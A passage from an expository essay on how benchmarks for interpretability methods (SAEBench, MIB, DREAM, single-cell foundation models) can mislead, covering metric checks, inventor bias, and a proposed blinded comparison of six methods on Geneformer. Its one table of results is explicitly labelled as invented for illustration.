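| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 features removed, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. At the default setting, a perfect oracle, meaning an SAE whose features are exactly the first 4,096 true ones, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Without the oracle in the comparison, SCR looks acceptable at this setting.

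TPP scores at the default setting were unrelated to the truth. At 500 features TPP did fairly well here, but its score at that setting fell during training on Gemma, so the two checks disagree. Sparse probing scores follow the truth better but bunch near the maximum. With 16 features, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99 percent accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

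Synthetic data can't settle how these tests behave on language models, because its true features are straight directions by construction, and their number and correlations are guesses. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC varied from 0.90 to −0.10 when he altered the synthetic model. But each altered version had only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations on five items vary widely by chance, so the misplaced oracle is stronger evidence against SCR.

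### What the most reliable test did differently

Chanin rates sae-probes as the most reliable test. It uses 113 datasets, while SAEBench's original sparse probing uses five. These are the datasets on which Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones. The test also sets each probe's regularisation strength by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the training data, so the result depends less on one arbitrary setting.

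Averaging over 113 datasets instead of 5 should cut independent noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{113/5} \approx 4.8$. On the main Gemma SAE, the standard deviation with one feature fell by more than that, from 0.009 to 0.001. On the Llama SAE, it stayed at 0.003. Chanin didn't test the two changes separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

Sae-probes also can't detect when an SAE's features point in the wrong directions. Chanin shuffled a Gemma SAE's dictionary so that every feature pointed in another feature's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, because a probe depends only on when features are active, not on their directions. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290, so one of the two tests that Chanin advises people to drop detected a defect that his preferred test missed.

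SAEBench's maintainers don't appear to have replied to the audit or revised the suite. Version 0.6.0 of their software package, *SAE Bench*, came out shortly before the audit, includes sae-probes and still lists SCR and TPP. Its documentation recommends comparing SAEs at several levels of sparsity, which guards against a different error.

The two doubtful tests, TPP and SCR, had already been used to support a prominent result. The *SAEBench* page on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, reports that Matryoshka SAEs did best on both tests, on RAVEL and on a test of feature absorption. Matryoshka SAEs may well be better, since they also recovered the known features best in the synthetic data, but TPP and SCR add little support for that conclusion.

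### When two metrics disagree

Two sound metrics can rank the same results in opposite orders, as CPR and CMD sometimes did for circuits. This also happened in Kendiukhov's kidney-cell runs with scGPT. He used F1 to measure how well each gene's 100 highest-scoring targets matched TRRUST. Between 200 and 1,000 cells, F1 fell in all nine runs, while the AUROC of the same attention scores improved. F1 fell again in seven runs between 1,000 and 3,000 cells.

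This can easily happen when true items are rare. Suppose a gene has 2,000 candidate targets, of which four are real:

| Cells | Ranks of the four real targets | Real targets in the top 100 | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 50, 90, 900, 1,200 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Many | 150, 200, 250, 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

With more cells, two real targets rise by hundreds of places and the other two slip just below the cut-off. AUROC counts every place equally, so it improves. F1 depends only on which side of the cut-off each target is on, so it falls. A biologist who can test 100 genes would want the ranking from fewer cells, but the ranking from more cells is better evidence that the scores contain information about regulation in general.

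The kidney data are an extreme case, with only 51 true pairs. If all 1,930 genes keep 100 targets each, the list has 193,000 pairs, and even if it contained all 51 true pairs, its F1 would be only $2 \times 51/(193{,}000 + 51) \approx 0.0005$. The actual scores were around 0.0001, or roughly ten true pairs, so a few pairs crossing the cut-off could account for much of the change. The nine runs share most of the same true pairs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

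Still, the decline is probably not just an accident of those pairs, because F1 against DoRothEA, the other database of regulators and targets, also fell in all nine runs. The top of the ranking became less stable too, with the small model's lists from different seeds having a Jaccard similarity of 0.57 with 200 cells and 0.31 with 1,000. Kendiukhov sensibly recommends reporting both metrics, but researchers should decide which one fits their question before they see the results.

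### Testing a benchmark before using it

These checks cost little compared with the comparison itself, and they should come first:

1. **Score a random method and a perfect oracle.** For a database of known links, the oracle is the database. If the oracle doesn't come first, or random scores come close to real ones, the metric needs changing. An oracle would have exposed both SCR's fault and the 0.0005 ceiling in the kidney data.
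2. **Repeat the seeds.** This means new seeds for the test and also for any training the method needs, since two SAEs trained in the same way can differ as much as two variants.
3. **Resample whole tasks, perturbations or training runs.** In Kendiukhov's main test, the AUROC for attention had a standard deviation of 0.147 across 280 silenced genes, which gives a standard error of $0.147/\sqrt{280} \approx 0.009$. Treating all 559,720 gene pairs as independent would give about 0.002 and make small leads look certain. To compare two methods, one should take the difference in their scores for each silenced gene and then resample the genes, so that genes that are hard for both methods don't add noise.
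4. **Publish the smallest difference the benchmark can detect.** The figure should state how many seeds and tasks it assumes, and the leaderboard should show any smaller lead as a tie. Anyone who moves the benchmark to a new model has to measure it again.

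## Who chooses the benchmark

A benchmark can pass all of these checks and still favour one method, because the person who chose its tasks, models and metric often invented one of the methods being compared. In Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a statistician recalls a genomics meeting with several talks on matching short DNA reads to a genome. Every speaker showed a performance table with their own method first and the same rival, Bowtie, second. All he could conclude was that Bowtie was best, since a high ranking from competitors is better evidence than a top ranking from a method's own inventor.

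### How honest authors flatter their methods

Those speakers could all have been biased without cheating. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, describe how the bias arises in ordinary work. Researchers try variants of a new method on a few datasets and keep the one that does best, which fits the method to those datasets. They look for a bug when the new method scores badly but tend to accept a bad score from a rival. They may also run a rival with poor settings because they don't know it well. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* warns against using obsolete versions of rivals for the same reason.

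Interpretability researchers have even more choices to make, such as which model and layer to study, what to patch in, and which examples to print. Each choice can be defensible and still determine which method wins. For example, Kendiukhov used different Geneformer layers for two cell lines.

### Ten equally good methods

A small simulation shows how strong the effect can be. In it, ten teams each invent an equally good method. On any task, a method scores 0.70 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each team tries its method on ten tasks and publishes the best score.

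The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the average published score is

$$0.70 + 1.54 \times 0.05 \approx 0.78 .$$

A team publishes a below-average score only if all ten of its scores fall below 0.70, which has a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that all ten teams publish above-average scores is therefore $(1023/1024)^{10}$, about 99 percent. In a typical run, the lowest published score is about 0.74 and the highest about 0.82, so readers also see a ranking that is entirely noise.

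Suppose each team also runs one rival method on the task it chose. That makes eleven scores from the same distribution, ten for the team's own method and one for the rival, and the rival wins only if its score is the highest of the eleven. The team's method therefore wins 10 times out of 11, or 91 percent of the time, compared with half the time on a fresh task.

If the teams published their averages over all ten tasks, the bias would disappear and the standard deviation would fall to about 0.016. The simulation overstates the problem when a method's random errors are correlated across tasks, because ten tasks then give the team fewer independent chances at a high score.

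### Winning at home

Boulesteix and colleagues examined 55 papers from 2010 to 2012 that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that it did worse than existing ones. About a third of these 43 said only that the new method performed similarly, without naming a particular advantage. The other 12 papers compared existing methods, and five found no clear winner.

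Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self‐assessment trap*, surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods, and found none that presented a method as good but not the best. Most papers claiming the best performance used only one or two metrics. When papers used more than two, most methods ranked below first on at least one.

These surveys can't show how much of the pattern comes from favourable tests, because researchers may not publish methods that lose. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) give better evidence of the size of the total bias in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*. They studied methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA, and looked for pairs of methods that had been compared at least twice, once in the paper introducing the newer one and again in work by people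 who had invented neither.

| Who made the comparison | Newer method won, by paper (percent) | Newer method won, by individual test (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors of the newer method | 94.7 | 83.2 |
| People who invented neither | 64.3 | 61.2 |

The newer methods still won more than half of the neutral comparisons, so they were probably a real improvement, but a much smaller one than their inventors reported. The by-paper figures come from 19 pairs of methods and 77 later comparisons, many of them overlapping, and Buchka and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals. The person who extracted the results also knew which papers were neutral.

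### Interpretability in genomics

The largest survey of interpretability practice is Zhou and colleagues' review of 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025. In 86 percent of the papers, researchers used a single interpretability method. In nearly half, they relied on visual inspection to judge whether the output made sense. Only 2.81 percent, about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to check an interpretation.

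Most of the papers showed one to three successes, typically without reporting how many other cases the researchers had examined. A few successes are easy to find, since a method that locates the right binding site in one sequence out of ten will produce three successes from about thirty sequences.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the papers. They gave it ten worked examples and had it check its own answers against the text. One team member also checked 100 random papers by hand. Agreement with the model was 100 percent on the number of methods, 96 percent on the type of validation, 97 percent on the number of successes and 99 percent on whether the paper reported a failure.

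This makes the 86 percent figure fairly secure for the papers in the survey. The 2.81 percent figure is less secure, because the model and the human disagreed on the type of validation in a larger share of papers, 4 percent. A sample of 100 would also contain only about three papers with laboratory experiments, too few to show how often the model missed them.

The search could also have missed papers. It matched abstracts against general words such as "interpretability" and the names of a few methods, including SHAP and LIME but not DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. Another search term was "attention mechanism", which appears in many abstracts only because attention is part of the model.

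The language model was also instructed to record zero successes for any paper that gave statistics over many cases and no individual examples, so a low count can mean careful work. The survey shows that researchers seldom report failures, but not how many they had, because it can't count the ones they left out of their papers.

### What blind scoring found

Since 2007, biologists have run blind tests of methods for inferring gene networks from expression data, a task people have also given to attention maps. In these tests, called the DREAM challenges, organisers hand out data and keep the answers until every team has submitted its predictions. According to *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, 40 teams submitted 413 sets of predictions to the third round. A few teams did well, but most made predictions no better than random.

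Combining the teams' predictions, including weak ones, sometimes worked better than any single method. *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* reports similar results from other rounds, and adds that no single network inference method was best across all challenges. Averaging also worked well in the 2025 shared task based on MIB.

*TIGRESS* describes the fifth round from an entrant's side. The team received tables of gene expression and a list of transcription factors, and had to rank possible regulatory links. The organisers revealed only after the deadline that one network was simulated and the others came from real organisms, including the bacterium *E. coli* and yeast. The team had no answers to tune its method on, so it picked some of the settings arbitrarily.

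A blind test works only once, and the answers from the fifth round are now public. Inventors of newer methods use them to test their own work. *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks*, which introduces a method called PORTIA, reports AUROCs for seven methods of 0.68 to 0.85 on the simulated network, 0.57 to 0.62 on *E. coli* and 0.51 to 0.54 on yeast. PORTIA leads on yeast and ties for first on *E. coli*. The low yeast scores are probably more informative than the ranking, since all seven methods did badly there, including the inventors' own.

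Blind scoring also can't stop a method from exploiting an assumption built into the test. The method that won a network challenge in the third round apparently relied on measurement noise being normally distributed, as it was in that round's simulated data. The organisers later changed the noise, and *ENNET* reports that the same method came seventh in the fourth round.

### Who made MIB

Boulesteix and colleagues propose three conditions for a neutral comparison. The comparison must be the main purpose of the paper, its authors should be reasonably neutral, and they should choose the data, methods and metrics rationally. MIB clearly meets the first condition and makes a serious attempt at the third, but it doesn't meet the second.

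Atticus Geiger, one of MIB's two joint first authors, also led the paper that introduced DAS. Michael Hanna led the work on EAP-IG-inputs with Yonatan Belinkov, who is credited with the idea for MIB. Geiger and Hanna both worked on the benchmark's code and ran baselines. DAS and EAP-IG-inputs each led their track in Mueller and colleagues' results.

There is no sign that anyone skewed the results. Mueller, Belinkov and David Bau had also co-written a well-known paper on circuits made of SAE features, yet MIB's results were unfavorable to SAEs. Any influence was more likely on the choice of test, since people who think interchange interventions are the right way to find a variable will build both a method and a benchmark around them. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that DAS's success is unsurprising, because it is the only method that learns its features from the causal model, and they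 treat its score as a reference point for unsupervised methods. They also say they did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any baseline in the variable track.

### The hidden test and the open door

MIB has several safeguards against this kind of bias. Its training data and one test set are public, so anyone can check the baselines. The benchmark's software computes the final score on questions entrants can't see, which prevents them from fitting a method to particular questions. But the hidden questions come from the same tasks and use the same metric, so any advantage the metric gives a method on the public test set will carry over to the hidden one.

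Repeated submissions can also weaken a hidden test. The hidden test for multiple-choice questions has only 50 items, so the score of a featurizer with a true accuracy of 80 percent has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/50}$, or 5.7 percentage points. A team that submitted ten equally good versions and reported the best could gain up to about nine points by luck. The real gain would be smaller, since similar versions make many of the same mistakes, but a limit on submissions would still help. For RAVEL, where the shared task produced its largest gains, Arad and colleagues list only one test set, not separate public and private ones.

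Open submission lets outsiders challenge the inventors if enough of them enter. The shared task attracted four teams with ten methods, compared with 40 teams in DREAM's third round. Two of the four teams shared eight of their nine members. Another team included two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov. Arad and a third member, Yaniv Nikankin, had also helped create MIB's datasets. Nothing suggests that they misused these roles, and their method did badly on one of the hidden tests. But a competition with so few outsiders can't show that the benchmark is fair to methods from elsewhere.

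Entrants could also choose which results to submit. In the circuit track, the ensemble team covered 3 of the 11 model-task pairs, and Nikankin's team covered 9. Arad and colleagues point out that gaps may reflect limited memory or a deadline. The gaps could also hide poor results, and readers can't tell which explanation applies. Giving each missing entry the score of a random circuit would remove the incentive to leave out bad results, though it would also penalize teams with little computing power.

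### Tasks nobody had studied

As another safeguard, MIB uses supposedly unstudied tasks, the multiple-choice and science questions. If people have refined their methods on the same few tasks for years, a new task shows whether the progress was real. The leading circuit method matched the full model less closely on these questions, mainly in Llama-3.1. Either the method had become too well adapted to the older tasks or the new ones are harder.

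The multiple-choice task was not entirely new, however. Mueller and colleagues cite a few earlier studies of the format, and they built their dataset by expanding one from a study by two of MIB's authors, Sarah Wiegreffe and Belinkov. A task also stops being unstudied once it joins a popular benchmark, so the organisers would have to add new tasks regularly to keep this safeguard.

Preregistration, or publishing the plan before seeing the results, works even where there is no competition. Zhou and colleagues recommend it for laboratory tests of an interpretation. Researchers would draw cases at random from across the whole range of importance scores, register them before the experiment and report every result, so that they can't test only the most promising cases. But a preregistered metric can still be bad, and when the data are public, nobody can verify that the researchers didn't run the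 analysis before registering it. MIB gives its entrants much of the same protection by fixing the prompts and metrics in advance. This protection doesn't extend to the original baselines, because some of the people who invented those methods also helped write the rules.

### Letting inventors tune but not choose

The best argument against independent evaluators is that inventors know how to run their own methods. For example, SAEs' scores on AxBench rose considerably when researchers who thought SAEs had been underrated chose the features and settings, though part of the gain came from dropping difficult concepts. Similarly, some of the fall from 94.7 to 64.3 percent in Buchka and colleagues' results could have happened because outsiders ran the newer methods badly, not because the inventors had exaggerated.

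Independent evaluators also have to make choices, and Boulesteix and colleagues concede that two neutral studies of the same question may disagree. The comparison studies they surveyed used a median of five datasets, which they consider too few.

But expertise in running a method is not a reason to let its inventor choose the test. A comparison can separate the two jobs:

1. Organisers with no method in the contest publish the kind of task, the metric, the computing budget and some practice data with answers.
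2. The inventors of each method tune it on the practice data, with the same number of attempts for everyone, and hand over finished code.
3. After the deadline, the organisers draw the test models and tasks at random from a pool they described in advance.
4. The organisers run all the code. Inventors may repair a crash, but they don't see any scores until the end.
5. The organisers publish every result, including failures and missing entries.

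Teams could use the practice data to choose their settings, whereas the TIGRESS team had to guess. The random draw would stop the organisers from picking tasks that suit a method they like, although they would still decide what goes into the pool.

This is more work than a leaderboard, because every round needs answers that nobody has seen. Planted models are the easiest source, since organisers can train new ones after the deadline, while a new set of laboratory perturbations costs far more. Neutral organisers may be even harder to find, because the field is small and many of the people who could run such a test have invented a method themselves. MIB could start with a smaller change by asking researchers from outside its author list to choose the next tasks and counterfactual prompts after entrants submit their code.

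## A worked design: six methods on one single-cell model

All these precautions can go into a single experiment. The model is the 18-layer Geneformer, and the question is which genes respond when a given gene is turned down. For each gene turned down, every method ranks the other genes, and a CRISPRi screen provides the measured responses for comparison. Development uses K562 leukaemia cells, and the final test uses RPE1 retinal cells.

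Nobody appears to have run all six method families on one model against one external target. Separate studies cover SAE features, tracing between those features, and transcoders, but each uses its own score, and most of the scores have no chance level for comparison.

### The SAE atlas

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained an SAE on each layer of Geneformer and scGPT. The Geneformer SAEs were trained on 2,000 untreated K562 cells. Each has 4,608 features, of which at most 32 are active on any one gene in a cell. To label a feature, he took the 20 genes that activate it most and checked whether they overlapped significantly with a known pathway or other gene group in five databases, including STRING and TRRUST. At least one label was found for 52 percent of 82,525 Geneformer features and 31 percent of 24,527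 scGPT features.

He then switched off 50 well-labelled features in layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time. The median effect on the output was 2.36 times as large at genes that matched the feature's label as at other genes. But a ratio above 1 is almost guaranteed, because the label comes from the genes on which the feature is most active, and switching the feature off has the largest effect at those genes. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, possibly because he had to give every gene the same expression value.

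For the test against CRISPRi, he ran Geneformer on 20 treated cells for each of 100 silenced genes and looked for features whose activity had changed. At least one feature changed for 92 of the genes. Of the 100 genes, 48 were transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, and for these he also checked whether the changed features were rich in those targets. Only 3 of the 48 passed (6.2 percent), short of the study's goal of 30 percent. With SAEs trained on a mixture of tissues, 5 passed.

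The study gives no chance level for these figures. With one test per factor at the usual 5 percent threshold, the expected number of chance successes is 2.4 out of 48 factors. Testing several features per factor would raise that number, and the small gene lists would probably lower it. No factor passed with both sets of SAEs, which also suggests that the successes were due to chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer rather than in the SAEs. But both sets of SAEs went through the same test, with 20 cells per gene and an incomplete database, so the test could also be the limit. Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because Geneformer's input came from treated cells. Their RNA already shows the response, so a feature could change even if the model had learned nothing about regulation.

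### Tracing from feature to feature

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov measured how these features affect one another. He chose 120 of the best-labelled Geneformer features from four layers and removed each one in turn from the activations of 200 K562 cells. He then ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in every feature in those layers. He counted a change as an edge if its average was more than half its standard deviation and it had the same sign in over 70 percent of cells. This gave 52,116 edges.

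Among the edges with labels at both ends, 52.9 percent joined features that shared at least one label. He calls this figure biological coherence and describes it as far above chance, but he doesn't calculate the rate expected by chance. He had picked the starting features for their many labels, and some linked pairs share more than a hundred, so random partners would often share one too. The figure was 53.0 percent in scGPT. In Geneformer it rose to 68.8 percent with the mixed-tissue SAEs and barely changed (68.5) when he then switched to different cells. This would be expected if coherence depended mostly on the labels. Redrawing the edges at random between features with matching label counts would give a proper baseline.

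Another check compared the edges with a map of features that tend to be active together. Between 91 and 95 percent of the affected features were also on the map. Kendiukhov takes this as support for both methods, but it provides almost none, because the map contained nearly every active feature. From layer 0 to layer 5, the map covered 4,101 of 4,576 active features (89.6 percent) and 90.6 percent of the affected features. For the other two pairs of layers, the two percentages were within 0.2 points of each other.

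Kendiukhov did measure a chance level for one comparison. Geneformer and scGPT shared 1,142 pairs of linked biological processes, compared with about 107 after the labels were shuffled. The models clearly share some structure, although both learned from human cells in which the same processes rise and fall together.

To test the edges against CRISPRi, he paired the top ten genes of each starting feature with the top ten genes of each feature it affected. The K562 screen covered 282,250 of these pairs, which involved 599 silenced genes.

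- **Direction:** the predicted direction of change was right for 56.4 percent of pairs.
- **Size:** the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.038.
- **Targets:** for 36 of the 599 genes, the predicted targets were enriched among the genes that responded, at an uncorrected 5 percent threshold. Chance would give about 30.

Kendiukhov compares the 56.4 percent with a chance level of 50, which may be too low. In Geneformer, removing a feature lowered the later feature in 80 percent of edges. Suppose 80 percent of the gene predictions are also downward, and 61 percent of the measured changes are. Predictions unrelated to the measurements would then be right in $0.8 \times 0.61 + 0.2 \times 0.39 \approx 0.57$ of cases. Shuffling the predictions among silenced genes would show the real chance level.

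Choosing features by their labels also restricts what tracing can find. Kendiukhov's *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced all 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5 and found that 8 of the 20 with the most edges had no label. But it used only 20 cells per feature. With so few, random variation around zero passes the size threshold almost 4 percent of the time, which is higher than the share of possible pairs it reported as edges (1.4 million, or about 2.5 percent). The sign rule removes some false edges, but many could remain.

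He also removed related features together. The joint effect was 74 percent of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 59 percent for triplets, so adding up single effects would overstate what a group does. He calls this redundancy, but components that back each other up would have a joint effect larger than the sum. The result looks more like features that carry overlapping information or pass it along a chain.

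### Transcoders in Cell2Sentence

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* covers a different model, Cell2Sentence, which reads a cell as a text list of gene names from most to least expressed. The team trained transcoders on heart cells and replaced all the MLPs with them. This raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. By this measure, the transcoders preserved $(12.67 - 4.63)/(12.67 - 2.48) = 79$ percent of the MLPs' contribution. But if the loss is in nats, as is usual, a rise of 2.15 means the typical probability of the right token fell to less than an eighth of its former value.

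Of 20 randomly chosen features, 7 responded consistently to a particular gene or gene family. Many of the others responded to fragments of gene names, such as the "OL" in GOLGA4 and GOLPH3, because the model splits those names into several tokens, as a language model would. Geneformer has one token per gene, so its transcoders wouldn't have this problem.

The team traced circuits for one cell, which the model had correctly identified as endothelial, a type that lines blood vessels. The circuit they show drew on VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, all associated with endothelial cells. However, the prompt listed the cell's 128 top-ranked genes, which for an endothelial cell will include many endothelial genes, so a circuit could include some of them by chance. The team reports no comparison with random genes from the list and no test against perturbations, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't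 measure its accuracy.

### The nearest thing to a joint comparison

In *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) come closest to comparing all the methods at once. They applied six methods, including attention, probes, SAEs and gene deletion, to scGPT, transformers they trained themselves, and simulated cells with planted regulators. They tested each method against its own control rather than a shared external target, and they didn't include transcoders or circuit discovery.

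Most of the methods did poorly when tested against controls. A probe could read a cell's general state, mostly its sequencing depth and cell type, from every layer. But swapping that state between cells along the probe's directions transferred only 0.23 percent of the difference in output, less than swapping along random directions did. Single attention heads separated TRRUST pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.80, but all of that separation came from how much attention each gene gives or receives overall. The attention specific to each pair performed near chance.

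Random directions matched known pathways at least as often as trained SAE features, so the atlas's 52 percent is weak evidence that its features are special. Fewer than 5 percent of SAE features reappeared when the team retrained the SAE. Gene deletion did better, ranking the planted regulators in the simulated cells more accurately than gene frequency alone could, provided that the expression values carried information.

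### Turning six outputs into rankings

In the proposed comparison, every method uses only untreated cells, which avoids the problem with the atlas's test. Each method scores every pair of a silenced gene A and a candidate gene B, then ranks the candidates for each A by the size of their scores.

| Method | Score for A and B | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Attention analysis | Weight with which B's token draws on A's | May reflect how much attention each gene gets overall |
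| Probe | Prediction from both genes' activations | May learn from its labels instead of the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | Similarity between the features active on A and on B | Is the same from A to B as from B to A |
| Transcoder | Total contribution of paths from A's features to B's | Describes an imitation of the model |
| Causal tracing | Change in the output at B after patching A's activation | Geneformer predicts which gene is present, not its level |
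| Circuit discovery | Total score of the edges that reach B | Discards most of the circuit |

The probe needs a term that combines the two genes' activation vectors, such as $a^{\mathsf T} W b$, where $a$ is the silenced gene's vector and $b$ is the candidate's, each averaged over untreated cells. An ordinary linear probe computes $u \cdot a + v \cdot b$. For a given silenced gene, $u \cdot a$ is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on $v \cdot b$ and is the same whichever gene the experimenter silences. With 1,152 dimensions, $W$ has about 1.3 million entries, far too many to fit with data from a few hundred silenced genes, so the team would have to restrict it to a low rank.

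Transcoders have difficulty here because A and B are separate tokens, and only attention moves information between tokens. The path calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, so the graph will miss any effect A has on B by changing where B's token draws its information from. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately without computing it in the same way, and that penalising differences between their derivatives during training is a partial remedy.

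Causal tracing needs an altered version of each cell. Geneformer receives genes in order of expression, so the natural way to imitate silencing A is to move it to the end of the list. The team would copy A's activation from the altered cell into the original and measure the change in the model's score for B, with B hidden. Moving A also shifts every gene below it up by one place. Moving a random gene from the same position would control for this shift.

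Circuit discovery fits this design worst. Finding a separate circuit for each pair would mean more than half a million circuits in K562 alone. One circuit per silenced gene is feasible, with the original and altered cells as the prompt pair. Adding up the edges that end at B's position then gives a ranking. But this ranking discards the heads and MLPs that carry out the computation, which circuit discovery is meant to find. A poor score would therefore be little evidence about how well circuit discovery works in its usual role.

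### Splits, baselines and the smallest gain that counts

The development data could be the 280 silenced genes and roughly 2,000 candidates that Kendiukhov used to test attention. The team divides both lists into fifths, trains on four fifths of each, and tests only on pairs in which both genes are held out, about 56 silenced genes and 400 candidates at a time. Holding out silenced genes prevents a method from memorising the response to each one. Holding out candidates matters most for the probe, which could otherwise learn to identify a gene from its activations and predict a response because that gene responds to almost everything. The team should also report results with only one list held out, because a gain that disappears when both are held out probably came from memorisation.

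The simple features are average expression, variance and detection rate. When the candidates aren't new, a stronger baseline is how often each one responded to the training perturbations. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) suggests that such baselines do so well because most of the information in gene expression is the same whatever the perturbation, and the signal specific to each perturbation is sparse. A black-box baseline is also necessary. It moves A to the end of the list and measures the change in Geneformer's output, without accessing the model's internals.

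Each method's scores are converted to ranks within each silenced gene's list, then entered into a regression with the simple features. The labels are the same for every method. A method's result is its gain, the AUROC with its scores minus the AUROC without them, calculated separately for each silenced gene and then averaged.

The team sets the smallest gain of interest at 0.005 in advance. In the K562 data, a silenced gene has on average about 56 responding genes and 1,943 others, so a gain of 0.005 moves a typical responding gene up by $0.005 \times 1{,}943 \approx 10$ places. That is a modest improvement for a biologist, and a method with a smaller gain has little practical use for this task.

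The team estimates uncertainty by resampling whole silenced genes. If the gain varies between silenced genes with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error with 280 genes is $0.03/\sqrt{280} \approx 0.0018$. Testing six methods gives six chances of a false success, so the team uses 99.2 percent intervals instead of 95 percent ones. These wider intervals extend about 0.0047 on either side of the estimate. With the 1,167 silenced genes that Kendiukhov evaluated in RPE1, they would extend about 0.0023.

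A method passes if its whole interval lies above 0.005, fails if the whole interval lies below, and is otherwise undecided. By this rule, attention fails in K562, because Kendiukhov found a gain of −0.0004 with a narrow interval that lies entirely below 0.005.

### Controls

Several checks have to come before the final test:

1. **A positive control.** The changes measured in half of each silenced gene's cells have to raise the AUROC by at least 0.005 when the other half supplies the answers.
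2. **Random weights.** Every method also runs on an untrained Geneformer. SAEs, transcoders and probes need retraining for this.
3. **Repeated training.** The team trains each SAE, transcoder and probe from five seeds, and the interval includes the variation between them.
4. **Fidelity.** For causal tracing and circuit discovery, the team checks that patching A changes the activations at B's position in later layers. For transcoders, it measures how often the replacement model's top prediction matches Geneformer's.
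5. **A planted network.** The same architecture learns from simulated cells whose regulatory network is known, and every method has to recover the responses there.

The last control distinguishes a method that fails from a model that never learned the biology, which is a real possibility with Geneformer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues provide a template in their test on 128 simulated genes. They compared attributions with the measured changes, which show how much information about the network the data contain, and with the model's own predicted changes, which serve as a black-box baseline. The measured changes matched the true network far better than any attribution did. Attributions to the perturbation input did about as well as the model's predicted changes, so looking inside the model added little on this test. They also scored everything against 999 rewired networks, and they examined a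 second simulated cell type only after finalizing the analysis.

The simulated model must predict held-out perturbations well, or a method's failure on it would be as ambiguous as a failure on Geneformer. Training the model on some perturbed cells should help. A method that passes could still fail on real cells, which have thousands of genes and far messier dynamics.

### Who holds the final test

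A group with no method in the comparison holds the RPE1 scoring code. Each method's developers submit finished code, with the layer, seeds and all other settings already fixed using K562, and they see no RPE1 scores until all the methods have run. The group scores the methods only on silenced genes that weren't in the K562 development set, because silencing the same gene may well have similar effects in both cell lines.

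RPE1 is no longer a fully hidden test, because Kendiukhov has published attention's scores there layer by layer, with layer 6 (0.776) beating layer 15 (0.748). Choosing the layer on K562 helps only if the developers ignore those scores. Zhang and colleagues also used CRISPRi screens in Jurkat (T-cell leukaemia) and HepG2 (liver cancer) cells, which would be useful additional tests but are public too. The safest choice is a new screen that a laboratory agrees to withhold until the code is submitted.

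### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. They show gains in AUROC over simple features that score 0.940 in RPE1 by themselves.

| Method (invented results) | Gain in RPE1 | Interval | Gain with random weights | Gain on planted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention analysis | 0.000 | −0.002 to 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
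| Probe | 0.012 | 0.010 to 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| Transcoder | 0.004 | −0.002 to 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| Causal tracing | 0.009 | 0.007 to 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Circuit discovery | 0.017 | 0.015 to 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.080 |
| Black-box baseline | 0.009 | 0.007 to 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| Positive control | 0.030 | 0.027 to 0.033 | Not applicable | 0.100 |

The positive control gains 0.030, so the test can detect information about specific pairs of genes.

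Attention fails in RPE1 and on the planted network, where the information is known to be in the model. So this way of reading attention doesn't extract the information, and the failure doesn't show what Geneformer has learned.

The SAE also fails in RPE1 but does well on the planted network. Since it can find such information when it exists, its failure on Geneformer is some evidence that the information is missing, at least from the layer the team chose. But causal tracing and circuit discovery do find something in Geneformer in this table, so more likely the SAE lost the information or the information is in another layer.

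The probe would have passed without the random-weights column, which shows that it gains almost as much on the untrained model as on the trained one. Nearly all of its lead comes from the labels and the input, and only about 0.001 comes from anything Geneformer learned.

For transcoders, the interval includes both zero and gains well above 0.005, perhaps because results varied across the five training runs. The result is inconclusive, and reporting it as "no significant effect" would be misleading. Testing more silenced genes would help only if the variation came mainly from the genes rather than the training runs.

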